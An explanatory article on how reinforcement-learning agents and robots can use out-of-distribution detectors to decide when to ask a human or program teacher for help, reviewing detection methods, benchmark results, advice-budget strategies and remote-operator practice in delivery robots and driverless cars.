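# Out-of-distribution detection as the trigger for a teacher's help in reinforcement learning

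## What does an agent have to decide when it can ask a teacher for help?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards for the results. Engineers can pair the program with a more capable teacher, either a person or another program, that steps in when the learner is likely to go wrong. The teacher's time is limited, so the system has to decide at each moment whether to ask for help. One proposal bases this decision on an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, software that measures how much the current situation differs from those in the learner's training. Operators of delivery robots and driverless cars, which already get help from remote humans, face a practical version of this problem.

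### A delivery robot and its operator

For example, a small wheeled robot might carry parcels from an office building's mailroom to people's doors, while a human operator in another city can see through its camera. Time is divided into steps, say two per second. At each step t, the robot receives a state s_t, which consists of the camera image, its position on the floor plan, its battery level and the room number on the parcel. It then takes an action a_t, such as rolling forward, turning, stopping or calling the elevator. The next state is partly random because people walk about and elevator waits vary. The designer sets a reward of +1 for a parcel delivered to the right door, −1 for a collision and 0 for everything else. An episode is one delivery, starting in the mailroom and ending at the door or when a time limit is reached.

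The robot's policy, π, is its rule for choosing actions. Given a state, it returns an action or a probability for each possible action. Learning means changing the policy to raise the expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Researchers call this setup a Markov decision process because the next state depends only on the current state and action.

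Some robots in this literature use imitation learning, in which the policy learns to copy a teacher's actions without any reward. They face the same decision about when to call the teacher.

### What the teacher does when it steps in

The agent is the student (or "novice", or "learner") and its helper is the teacher (or "expert", "mentor", "supervisor"). Torrey and Taylor, in *Teaching on a Budget*, introduced a framework in which a teacher program suggests actions to a student program as it learns, but only a limited number of times. They tried several ways of distributing this advice in two standard test problems, Mountain Car and Pac-Man, and found that the same amount of advice can affect learning differently depending on when the teacher gives it.

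A teacher can advise the student by suggesting an action for it to carry out, or take over and control the robot directly for a while. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a 2017 paper on advice budgets, assumes that the student always follows the advice. Advice of that kind amounts to a takeover lasting one step.

Commercial driverless fleets mostly use advice that the vehicle can reject. *Advice, not control* (2026), by the robotaxi company Waymo, describes remote staff who answer specific requests from a car, whose driving software can then use or reject the answer. Tesla also lets remote staff take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an inquiry into seven American firms by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Network delay is one reason for caution about takeover. The inquiry cites research suggesting that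 a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and firms reported average one-way delays of 100 milliseconds to at least 300. Software that can reject advice may still follow bad advice. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote helper.

The student also has to decide what to do while it waits. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) explains that Aurora's driverless trucks send a trigger to remote staff in situations such as an unusual road closure. If nobody replies, the truck makes a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. This is easier for the delivery robot because it can usually just stop.

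Help serves different purposes during learning and after deployment. While the student is still learning, it also learns from each intervention, so asking for help can be worthwhile even when a mistake would do no harm. The student may eventually stop needing the teacher, and may even outperform it. In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026), a driving policy from one setting guides a student learning in another. The teacher crashed far less than the untrained student, but the trained student earned more reward than the teacher, drove faster and had lower safety costs.

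After deployment, a request for help is mainly meant to prevent an immediate failure, and the student's policy may never change again. The same method can be used both in training and after deployment. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) trained robots by imitation, with a human taking over at selected moments, and kept this arrangement after deployment. With the human still on call, the robots completed every trial of a simulated peg-insertion task and a physical cable-routing task. These results are for the robot and human together, so they are weak evidence of how well the robot would do alone.

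### Who starts the exchange

In Torrey and Taylor's original arrangement the teacher watches and decides. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* formalizes this by giving the teacher one extra option besides the student's actions, "no advice", which leaves the student to act on its own. The teacher then needs a rule for choosing between silence and speech. One such rule, which *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets out, scores the importance of a state by the gap between the teacher's best and worst action values:

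I(s) = max_a Q_teacher(s, a) − min_a Q_teacher(s, a)

The teacher advises when I(s) exceeds a threshold and some budget remains. Suppose that in a wide corridor the delivery robot's best action is worth 0.90 and its worst 0.85, because any small error is easy to correct. The importance is then 0.05. At the edge of an elevator the values might be 0.90 and −0.80, for an importance of 1.70. With a threshold of 1, the teacher would advise only at the elevator. The score measures how much the choice of action matters, but not whether the student has seen an elevator before or already handles elevators well.

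The main problem with having a teacher monitor the student is that it must do so constantly. Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2020), in *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty*, call this impractical because communication and attention are limited. They add that the teacher cannot see the student's internal model, so it has to judge from the outside. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda on agents that ask for help, argues that deployed systems face the same problem. There are too few human supervisors as the number of systems grows, and even with one person per system, human reactions may be too slow to check every action first. A second AI system could do the monitoring, but it too may fail in unfamiliar conditions.

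Commercial experience supports this. Lee (2026) reports in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* that one remote operator at a Seoul food-delivery service can now oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three at the start. The company credits a change in its monitoring system, which now assigns operators a task only when a robot needs intervention instead of having them watch every robot continuously. The robots also improved over the same period, with interventions per delivery falling to about an eighth of their initial level, so the monitoring change probably does not explain the whole gain. Waymo has about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43, and they do not monitor the cars continuously.

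The student's side can instead start the exchange, which is known in the literature on advice as "student-initiated" help. *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this as the primary choice when the student is a deep neural network. Robotics researchers make a similar distinction between "human-gated" methods, where the person decides when to intervene, and "robot-gated" methods, where software does. In jointly initiated schemes, both sides help decide when the exchange starts.

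"The student asks" is often shorthand for a separate rule deciding when the teacher should help. Hoque and colleagues use a switching policy, which takes the current state and returns whether the student or the teacher should be in control. This rule may use the student's internal workings, but it is not part of the policy that steers the robot. An OOD detector with a threshold is one such rule, and an engineer can add it to a student that never learned to ask for help.

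### Unfamiliar states and two kinds of uncertainty

Distribution shift means that the conditions in which a system is used differ from those in which it was trained. The delivery robot, for example, might be trained in one building in summer and deployed in another in December. An OOD state is a single state unlike those in some reference set, usually the student's training data. The reference set needs stating because a lobby can be unlike anything in the robot policy's training data but similar to some of the millions of photographs used to train a camera model.

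Even then, the term has no generally agreed definition, as *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) observes. The paper separates two ideas that often go under the one name: whether the test data come from a different source than the training data, and where we can trust a particular model's predictions. These can differ, because a model may do badly on a rare input that its finite training set barely covered, even when training and test conditions are identical.

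The kind of shift matters too. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that has to fly at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. The inputs have changed, but the right label for any given image has not. They also describe a drone whose motors slowly wear out, making its learned motion model dangerously inaccurate. The office robot's wheels could wear out in the same way. Each "turn left" might then turn it a little less than before while its camera images looked exactly as they did in training, and a detector that checked only the images would miss the change.

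In reinforcement learning, the student can also cause the shift, since its actions determine which states come next. A robot that copies a careful human driver may make a small steering error, end up closer to the wall than the human ever went, and have no example of how to get back. Hoque and colleagues cite this mismatch between demonstrated and visited states as a reason to bring in a teacher during learning.

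Unfamiliarity is tied to epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from missing knowledge and that more data would remove. It is not tied to aleatoric uncertainty, which is due to chance and remains no matter how much data the agent has. If the delivery robot meets a new type of glass door, it may not know whether to push or wait, but one demonstration would show it what to do. Neither the robot nor the operator can predict which of two identical elevators will arrive first, and a thousand more deliveries would not help.

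Plaut's example of the first kind is a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered counter and, once deployed, finds a vase there. Its training data included no vases, so it can't tell from them whether breaking one would be good, bad or neutral. More practice on empty counters wouldn't settle the question, but a person could answer it at once, which makes this the strongest case for asking. Plaut would also have an agent refer risky decisions to its supervisor when the uncertainty is pure chance. The supervisor can't predict the outcome any better and may well take the gamble, but it is then the supervisor who decides to take it.

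### The threshold rule and its errors

Nearly all of these triggers share one form. Some function gives the current state a score, and the system compares the score with a threshold τ:

the teacher acts at step t if score(s_t) > τ; otherwise the student acts.

An OOD detector produces a novelty score, which is higher the less the state resembles the reference set. Other triggers use a risk estimate (a learned prediction of how likely the student is to fail from this state) or a confidence score computed from the student's action probabilities. When a low score is the warning sign, as with the probability of the student's preferred action, the student asks for help if the score is below the threshold rather than above it.

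Under the rule as written, the agent decides at every step whether to ask for help. Systems in which the human takes over for longer need a second rule for handing control back, since each handover (a context switch) takes the human time. Hoque and colleagues' system returns control to the robot once the robot's proposed action is close to the human's and the estimated risk is low. In the experiments Plaut describes, the mentor keeps control until the episode ends, a choice meant for high-stakes uses.

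The trigger can make two kinds of error. A miss is a time step on which the student needed help but the trigger didn't request it, and a false alarm is one on which the trigger requested help the student didn't need. The request rate, which Plaut calls the ask-for-help percentage, is the share of time steps on which the student asks for help.

Suppose one delivery takes 200 steps and the trigger fires on 10 of them, a request rate of 5%. Seven of the 10 come as the robot passes a Christmas tree in the lobby. It never saw a tree in training, but the lobby is wide and it would have passed without help. The other three come at the new glass door, where the robot is stuck. Later it spends four steps lining up badly with the gap at the elevator's edge, which it saw hundreds of times in training but never learned to cross reliably. The trigger doesn't fire on any of those steps, and a wheel jams.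 That delivery contains seven false alarms and four misses. A trigger that fired on 10 random steps would have the same request rate, so the rate measures how much of the teacher's time a system uses but not whether it asks when it needs help.

Request rates are easy to record, but outsiders can't always obtain them. All seven firms in the Markey inquiry refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. The Seoul robots' 99.2% is the share of distance traveled without intervention, which is related to a request rate but not the same.

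Misses and false alarms are harder to count, because both depend on what would have happened otherwise. Once the operator has steered past the tree, nobody sees what the robot would have done. Researchers can find out in a simulator by restoring the saved state and letting the student continue alone, but they mostly can't do this in a real building. A miss tends to be noticed only after a later failure, and it may be unclear which step was the last good moment to call for help.

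Using novelty as the trigger assumes that the states unfamiliar to the student are the ones where it needs help. There is good reason to believe something like this, since learned models often become unreliable on data unlike their training data. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021) accordingly suggests that a mobile robot that detects an OOD input could enter a fail-safe mode or hand control to a human operator. But whether a state is unfamiliar depends on the data it is compared with, not on how well the student would do from that state. Even a detector that fired on every unfamiliar state and no other would still call the operator to the Christmas tree, where the robot doesn't need help, and fail to call at the elevator, where it does. Better detection cannot remove these errors, and how much they matter depends on how often unfamiliar states are also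 the ones where the student needs help in practice.

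## How does a detector measure that a state is unfamiliar?

Practical detectors learn a summary of the states from the student's training and compute a number that is small on those states and tends to be larger on other states. A simpler detector could store every training state and measure how far the current state is from the nearest one. This works badly for a robot with a camera, because two images of the same corridor can differ in most of their pixels, while a new glass door changes only a few.

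The oldest way to summarize the training states is by their average and spread. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a test suite for reinforcement learning, includes a baseline of this kind called the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far a state lies from the training average, relative to how much the training states vary. For a single measurement x, the squared distance is (x − μ)²/σ², where μ is the training mean and σ the standard deviation. Most newer scores use neural networks.

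### Learned errors and distances

Random network distillation starts with a network f whose weights are random and never change. It turns each state into a short list of numbers that have no meaning in themselves. A second network, the predictor g, trains on the student's states to reproduce those numbers. Its remaining error is the novelty score:

score(s) = ‖g(s) − f(s)‖²

Suppose f maps a corridor image to (0.30, −0.70). After training, the predictor gives (0.31, −0.69) for that image, so the score is 0.0002. For the new glass door, f gives (0.90, 0.20), but the predictor was never trained on such an image and gives (0.10, −0.40), so the score is 1.00.

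Researchers at OpenAI introduced the method in 2018 to reward game-playing agents for exploring, and Ilhan and colleagues later used it to decide when a student should ask for advice. The method needs no examples of unfamiliar states. If the predictor keeps training after deployment, a place's score falls as the robot returns to it. However, the error on a new state is not guaranteed to be large. If the predictor happens to generalize well to the glass door, the door will score as familiar.

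Deep SVDD (short for "support vector data description") trains a network φ to map all familiar states close to one point. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the procedure. First, an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, trains on the normal data. The average of the compressed versions becomes the center c. The engineer then discards the reconstructing half and trains the compressing half to minimize

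(1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σₗ ‖Wₗ‖²

The first term is the average squared distance of the n training states from the center, and the second keeps the network's weights W small. A new state's score is its squared distance from the center, ‖φ(x) − c‖². A variant in *Unsupervised Deep One-Class Classification with Adaptive Threshold based on Training Dynamics* (2023) also learns a radius for the sphere and lets some training points fall outside it.

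A network can minimize this objective's distance on the training data by outputting c for every input, but then unfamiliar states also have zero distance, which makes the detector useless. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) calls preventing this collapse a recurring question for such methods. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) points out that even without a collapse, pulling the training data toward the center does not spread them evenly through the sphere. The sphere can contain large empty regions, and an unfamiliar state that lands in one gets a low score.

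### Disagreement between models

Another approach is to train several copies of a model and measure how much their outputs differ. Each copy trains on its own random resample of the data, a procedure called bootstrapping. For M policies that each output an action a₁(s), …, a_M(s), with average ā(s), the score is the variance:

score(s) = (1/M) Σₘ ‖aₘ(s) − ā(s)‖²

In a corridor, five copies of the delivery robot's policy might choose steering values of 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, with a variance of 0.0002. At the glass door, where no training data constrain them, they might choose −0.6, −0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7, with a variance of 0.22. Hoque and colleagues use this kind of variance as the novelty score for their robots.

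*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to action values. Its network has ten output heads on shared hidden layers, and in the bootstrapped version each training example reaches only a random subset of the heads. The variance across heads is used to estimate epistemic uncertainty, which earlier work had found to be roughly inversely proportional to the density of training data. These ensembles detected altered environments more reliably than Monte Carlo dropout, which needs less computation because it gets several answers from one network by switching off random units, but which did not detect the changes reliably. The copies in an ensemble usually share an architecture, so they may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, which would keep the variance low even in an unfamiliar state.

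### Predicted and observed transitions

A dynamics-based detector learns what normally happens next. Given a state and an action, it predicts the next state and compares the prediction with what the sensors then record. A well-known example from 2023 is the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, or PEDM. Each of its networks predicts a range of possible next states, and the detector draws several samples ŝ from each. In OOD-RL-Bench the score is the squared distance to the closest sample:

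score_t = min ‖s_{t+1} − ŝ‖²

Suppose the delivery robot issues a command that normally turns it by about 30 degrees, and the samples are 28, 29, 30, 31 and 32. A turn of 31 degrees matches a sample, so it scores 0. With worn wheels the robot turns only 24 degrees, which is 4 degrees from the nearest sample, so the score is 4² = 16. This detector can therefore catch a change that leaves every camera image looking normal. But the score depends on the next state, so it can be computed only after the action, and the trigger can call the teacher only for the following step.

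### Why a student can be confident in a state it has never seen

The detector computes confidence scores from the outputs of the student's policy network, without a reference set. The network assigns a number ℓ_a, called a logit, to each action a and converts the logits into probabilities with p_a = exp(ℓ_a) / Σ_b exp(ℓ_b).

For a simplified delivery robot, let x be the brightness of the floor ahead, measured in standard deviations from the training average. In training, a bright floor meant an open corridor and a dark one meant an obstacle. The robot learned the logits 1.5x for "forward", 0 for "turn" and −1.5x for "stop" from data in which x stayed between −2 and 2. It now reaches the glass door with a low sun behind it, where x is 6.

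| Score | Formula | Warning sign | Corridor, x = 1 | Sunlit door, x = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | max p_a | low | 0.79 | 0.9999 |
| Margin | highest p_a − second highest | low | 0.61 | 0.9998 |
| Entropy | −Σ p_a ln p_a | high | 0.62 | 0.001 |
| Energy | −ln Σ exp(ℓ_a) | high | −1.74 | −9.00 |
| Mahalanobis distance | (x − μ)²/σ² | high | 1 | 36 |

The door scores as safer than the corridor on all four confidence measures, and the robot drives into the glass. Only the novelty score in the last row flags the door as unfamiliar. The policy extrapolates linearly far beyond its training data, and its logits grow with distance from that data. Energy differs from the other three confidence scores because it depends on the overall size of the logits. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 5. This dependence can help when unfamiliar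 inputs produce small logits, but the door produces large ones.

*Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) describes an earlier comparison of uncertainty methods in which most remained highly confident on entirely unfamiliar data. Entropy can also be high in a familiar state. A robot that has passed the same pillar a thousand times, equally often on the left and the right, may give each side a probability of 0.5 even though both actions are fine.

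### What the detector takes as input

The same formula can give different results depending on how the state is represented. Raw observations contain everything the sensors record, so a detector that uses them can respond to a Christmas tree or a new carpet whether or not it matters to the task. Raw observations also tend to have many dimensions, which makes it hard to estimate how common a given one is. For tests on a simplified version of the video game Breakout, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compressed about 1,600 binary pixels into 128 numbers before giving them to any detector.

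The detector can instead use the student's hidden features, the numbers that its network computes between the observation and the action. There are fewer of them than there are numbers in the observation, and they leave out much irrelevant detail. But training mainly preserves information that helped the student choose actions. Plaut's coffee robot never had to notice objects on the counter, so an image with a vase might produce the same features as an image without one. If two states have identical features, any score computed from those features will also be identical.

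Action probabilities retain even less information about the state than the features do, because the network computes them from the features. They can show that the student rates several actions about equally, but not that its training included no vases. Some students don't produce action probabilities. For example, a policy may output a single steering value, with no alternative to compare it with.

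Some changes only show up across several steps. If a camera starts delivering its images a few steps late, each image is still familiar, so a detector has to compare it with earlier images or actions to detect the delay. But a detector that checks transitions can miss an unfamiliar state. If the robot enters a new wing of the building where floors and doors behave as usual, a dynamics model may predict each step correctly and give no warning.

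None of these inputs includes the reward. When Mittag and colleagues changed only the rewards in recorded runs, the transition detectors' scores stayed the same, while a comparison detector that used the rewards detected the change.

### The noisy-television problem

Suppose the lobby has a television showing random static, and the robot passed it hundreds of times in training. A detector that predicts the next camera image will still be wrong at every step. The name "noisy-television problem" comes from a thought experiment about an exploring agent that earns rewards for surprise and therefore stays in front of the screen forever. When a model makes a single prediction f(s, a) of the next state s′, its expected squared error has two parts:

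E‖s′ − f(s, a)‖² = ‖E[s′] − f(s, a)‖² + Var(s′)

The epistemic part of the prediction error shrinks with more training, but the aleatoric part never does, so the trigger keeps calling the operator to a harmless screen. Mittag and colleagues likewise note that a large prediction error may mean that something abnormal has happened, or only that the transition is hard to predict.

In random network distillation, the predictor's target depends only on the current state, so the target contains no randomness. Static can still cause false alarms, because every frame is a new image and the predictor may not have learned to handle static in general. An ensemble does better in principle, because with enough data all its members predict the same average gray picture, and their disagreement falls even though each prediction is wrong. PEDM learns how widely outcomes vary and compares the actual outcome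 with the nearest of its sampled predictions. This helps when only a few quantities are random, such as an elevator's waiting time, but with thousands of random pixels even the nearest sample is far from the actual outcome.

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, deliberately count a state as OOD if its outcome is highly random, however much data the student has. This may be a sensible warning for a robot on ice, but it is a false alarm for a robot beside a television. The formula cannot distinguish the two cases because it does not include the consequences of the randomness.

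### How well detection works in reinforcement learning

Most tests report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The measure doesn't depend on a threshold, so a high value doesn't guarantee a usable alarm.

In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) call changes to the agent's observations "sensory" anomalies and changes to how the world responds to its actions "semantic" anomalies. They criticize earlier tests for using noise that is independent at each step, because real faults often persist. Dust on a lens, for instance, distorts every image in a similar way.

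In one set of tests, the student trained with random noise. At a random step in each test episode, the noise's correlation over time changed but its strength did not. PEDM, then the leading method, averaged an AUROC of 0.59 when the noise affected observations and 0.57 when it affected the underlying state. A new detector, DEXTER, outperformed the alternatives in 28 of 30 such settings. It computes 794 statistics over the last ten steps of each state variable, then measures how easily random cuts through the data separate the result from normal examples. But when the researchers severely changed the actions or physics of Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, PEDM scored 0.90 to 1.00 and DEXTER only 0.55 to 0.71. A detector can spot a severe change from a single surprising transition, but it may need a longer window to spot a subtle one.

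*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reduced the 794 statistics to two: the average over the window and a similarity, k = c · exp(−d/σ²), where d is the sum of the squared differences between the latest value and the earlier ones, and c and σ are constants. A lasting offset shifts the average, and unusual jitter changes k. DEEDEE trained in about 2 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER, and matched or beat it in 17 of 24 tests with correlated noise. PEDM scored higher than DEEDEE on four of five severe changes in Reacher, a robot-arm task, with scores of 0.95 to 0.99 compared with 0.65 to 0.72.

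Prashant and colleagues tried to detect both unfamiliar states and altered environments with one detector. It trains five autoencoders to reconstruct the next state given the current one, and raises an alarm only if all five reconstruction errors exceed a threshold. Across four tasks, the AUROC was 0.77 to 0.94 for unfamiliar states in an unaltered environment and 0.73 to 0.81 for altered environments. The method of Sedlmeier and colleagues did about as well on unfamiliar states in LunarLander, a simulated moon landing (0.850 against 0.852), but scored only 0.58 when gravity or wind changed.

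The guarantee in the paper's title is a minimum detection rate. The detection threshold is calibrated only on familiar transitions, so the guarantee depends on unfamiliar transitions producing errors at least as large. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate also brings a high false-positive rate.

OOD-RL-Bench, published in July 2026, tests eight detectors on nine faults in LunarLander. For each fault, the table gives the result for the detector with the highest AUROC. The last column is the share of normal steps that would set off an alarm with the threshold set to catch 95% of abnormal steps.

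| Fault | What changes | Best AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sensor noise | observations | 0.999 | 0% |
| Sensor values drop to zero | observations | 0.998 | 0% |
| Sensor values shuffled in time | observations | 0.999 | 0% |
| Sudden shift in all readings | observations | 0.997 | 1% |
| Delayed observations | observations | 0.697 | 85% |
| Engine command sticks | actions | 0.919 | 51% |
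| All movements scaled up | dynamics | 0.927 | 17% |
| Movements scaled up for one action | dynamics | 0.636 | 88% |
| Scaling grows gradually | dynamics | 0.869 | 49% |

Altered observations were very easy to detect, except for delays, but altered actions and dynamics were much harder. No detector was best at everything. PEDM had the highest average AUROC, 0.874, but took an average of 272 out of a possible 334 steps to raise an alarm, because its threshold was the highest score seen in normal validation data.

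The benchmark also exposed a flaw in the usual way of testing detectors. Prediction errors often rise during an episode even when nothing is wrong, for instance as the lander nears the ground. If researchers compare steps after a fault with earlier steps in the same episode, a score that simply rises with time will seem to detect the fault. When Mittag and colleagues instead compared each step with the same step of a fault-free run, one detector's average AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54. The 2024 and DEEDEE tests compared steps within episodes, so this drift may also have affected their figures.

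In November 2026 the same researchers extended the comparison to 15 detectors and six environments, with ten separately trained students in each. Eight of the detectors appeared to find faults in normal runs when judged in the old way. With matched steps, a new method, ACTI, did best, with an average AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM and 0.864 for ensemble disagreement. ACTI measures how unusual each transition's likelihood is for that point in the episode and averages the result over the last 20 steps. It also uses a second model that runs transitions backward, but that model brought no measurable benefit, and Mittag and colleagues recommend leaving it out.

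The 0.958 score came from four faults, three that altered observations and one stuck actuator. In LunarLander, ACTI scored only 0.81 when all movements were scaled up and 0.72 when the scaling grew gradually. On the four main faults, catching 95% of abnormal steps meant false alarms on 12.8% of normal ones. At that rate, the delivery robot would call its operator about 26 times during an uneventful 200-step delivery.

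These benchmarks mostly label a step as abnormal because a fault has begun, whether or not the student can cope with it. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro instead tested their detectors only on altered environments in which the trained agent failed. Their best ensemble result was an AUROC of 0.993, on a version of Cartpole with a pole four times as long. But they left out changes that the agent could handle, so the result doesn't show how often the detector would call a teacher for those.

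## How can a teacher use the detector while the student is still learning?

During training, the student learns from each intervention, so the rule for calling the teacher also affects the student's training data. A state that is unfamiliar early in training may become familiar later, so the engineer has to keep updating the detector and choose which states to train it on.

Two lines of research address this problem. In action advising, the teacher occasionally suggests a single action to a student that learns from rewards. In interactive imitation learning, the student copies the teacher, who usually takes control for many steps at a time.

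### How to spend a limited amount of advice

Early research on action advising gave the teacher a fixed advice budget and no detector. Torrey and Taylor compared several rules for when a teacher program should give its n pieces of advice. The simplest rule, early advising, gives advice in the first n states the student encounters. Importance advising saves it for states with a high importance score I(s), the gap between the teacher's best and worst action values. In mistake correcting, the student announces its intended action, and the teacher advises only if the state is important and the teacher would have chosen differently. Announcing every action requires extra communication, so in predictive advising the teacher instead predicts the student's next action from its past behavior.

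In Pac-Man, the teacher had a budget of 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of steps in one well-played game, and the student trained for 1,000 games. Mistake correcting consistently beat importance advising, which was usually slightly better than early advising. For students whose description of the game let them reach higher final scores, early advising was statistically no better than no advice, although the other rules helped. Weaker students did best when the teacher gave most of its advice within about 10 games, while stronger ones did best when the advice was spread over 20 to 100.

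Predictive advising matched mistake correcting in some Pac-Man tests, where the teacher guessed about 80% of the student's actions correctly. In Mountain Car, the teacher guessed only 44% to 59% correctly, and predictive advising was mostly no better than early advising. So advice helped most when the teacher knew the student was about to make a mistake, and a novelty score does not measure that directly.

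Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, objected that importance advising may spend advice on states the student has already practiced and neglect new ones. They let the student ask instead, when the five output heads of its network disagree. The score is the variance of the heads' value estimates Qᵢ(s, a), averaged over the actions:

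μ(s) = (1/|A|) Σ_a Varᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

Here |A| is the number of actions. Suppose the delivery robot is at the elevator, and its five heads estimate the value of "forward" as 0.8, 0.4, 0, −0.4 and −0.8, and the value of "stop" as 0.1, 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.1. The variance is 0.32 for "forward" and 0.008 for "stop". Their average is 0.164, which is above the threshold of 0.11 that Da Silva and colleagues used in their first test, so this robot would ask the teacher for help.

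That test used a small grid with holes to avoid, where the student could take up to 700 advised steps. The uncertain student tied with importance advising for the best reward but used less advice, because it stopped asking once its heads agreed. Importance advising and random advising both used all 700 steps. In the video game Pong, the uncertain student did better than both, again with less advice. The Pong result is less certain, since it comes from 20 runs and the published curves show only a 60% confidence interval.

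### A teacher who arrives late

As the student trains, its heads come to agree and an ordinary novelty score falls, whether or not a teacher has helped. Ilhan and colleagues pointed out that this causes trouble when the teacher is absent at first. Suppose the delivery robot practices alone for a month and learns to reach the upper floors by a long ramp, avoiding the elevator. Every state on the ramp is now familiar, and the heads agree. When an operator joins, the robot does not ask for help, so it never learns the shorter route.

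Their remedy, advice novelty, is to train the detector only on states where the student received advice. The detector uses random network distillation, so its score is the predictor's error. At each step, while some budget remains, the student does the following:

1. It computes the novelty n(s) of the current state.
2. It asks for advice with probability n(s)/η, or with certainty if that ratio exceeds 1. The constant η is set in advance.
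3. If it asks, it carries out the teacher's action, reduces the budget by one and trains the predictor once on this state.
4. If it doesn't ask, it acts on its own and leaves the predictor unchanged.

The student can therefore practice on the ramp for a month without making the ramp familiar to the detector. Many students store their experiences and learn from random samples of them later. A detector trained on the same samples takes a while to reflect new experiences. This scheme avoids that delay, though Ilhan and colleagues didn't test how much the delay matters. Training on one state at a time also lets the predictor partly forget older states, so the student occasionally asks about them again. This is deliberate, because carrying out an advised action does not guarantee that the student has learned it.

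The test of the teacher's late arrival used a 9-by-9 grid where the student received a reward only if it reached a goal within 50 steps. Training lasted 100,000 steps. When the teacher joined at step 25,000, students that relied on uncertainty or ordinary state novelty failed to learn from it, but students using advice novelty succeeded with budgets of both 5,000 and 50,000 pieces of advice.

The benefit was much smaller when the teacher was present from the start. Across five simplified Atari games with a budget of 50,000, advice novelty ended 20.3% above early advising on average, compared with 17.0% for ordinary state novelty. The difference between the two wasn't statistically significant in any single game. With a budget of 250,000, advice novelty ended 17.1% above early advising, but asking at random ended 15.9% above it and led to faster learning overall. The main evidence for advice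 novelty is therefore the late-teacher test, which Ilhan and colleagues ran only on the small grid.

A large advice budget can also hurt the student's performance. On the grid, a student that took 50,000 pieces of early advice spent half its training following the teacher, and its performance collapsed because it had too little experience of its own choices. None of the tested methods accounts for how much advice will be available later.

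### Unfamiliar to whom?

Advice novelty uses the same formula as ordinary state novelty but a different reference set. An engineer could compare the current state with the states the student has visited, the states the teacher has already advised on, or the states the teacher has mastered. The table shows what each comparison would detect for the delivery robot and its operator.

| Situation | Compared with the student's visits | Compared with past advice | Compared with the teacher's mastery |
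|---|---|---|---|
| New glass door, of a type the operator knows | unfamiliar, ask | unfamiliar, ask | familiar, advice is useful |
| Elevator edge the robot crossed badly 300 times before the operator joined | familiar, don't ask | unfamiliar, ask | familiar, advice is useful |
| Corridor the robot learned to handle alone | familiar, don't ask | unfamiliar, ask | familiar, but no advice needed |
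| Tight turn the operator demonstrated 20 times and the robot still gets wrong | familiar, don't ask | familiar, don't ask | familiar, advice is useful |
| Flooded basement that neither has seen | unfamiliar, ask | unfamiliar, ask | unfamiliar, advice may be bad |

A detector trained on past advice catches the elevator edge, which a detector trained on the student's visits misses, but it also raises some false alarms in the corridor until the operator has advised there a few times. Those false alarms may be worth tolerating during training, because the operator may know a better way through the corridor. Both detectors miss the tight turn, because the student can receive advice there without learning from it. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Learning by Reusing Previous Advice in Teacher-Student Paradigm*, similarly observe that in noisy environments, performing an advised action once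 may not be enough to master it. They let the student choose between exploring, asking for advice and reusing earlier advice, and this outperformed methods without reuse.

The teacher's own mastery indicates whether its advice is likely to be good, so it is better suited to blocking a request than to starting one. Some systems in which several agents learn together use one score for both purposes. Each agent counts its visits to a state, asks for advice where it has little experience and offers advice where it has more. *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* replaces the counts with random network distillation, so the method can work where exact states rarely repeat. The evidence is preliminary and comes from one grid world. Da Silva and colleagues object that visit counts need not match an agent's actual uncertainty. For example, an agent could fail in the same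 state many times and still be treated as an expert there.

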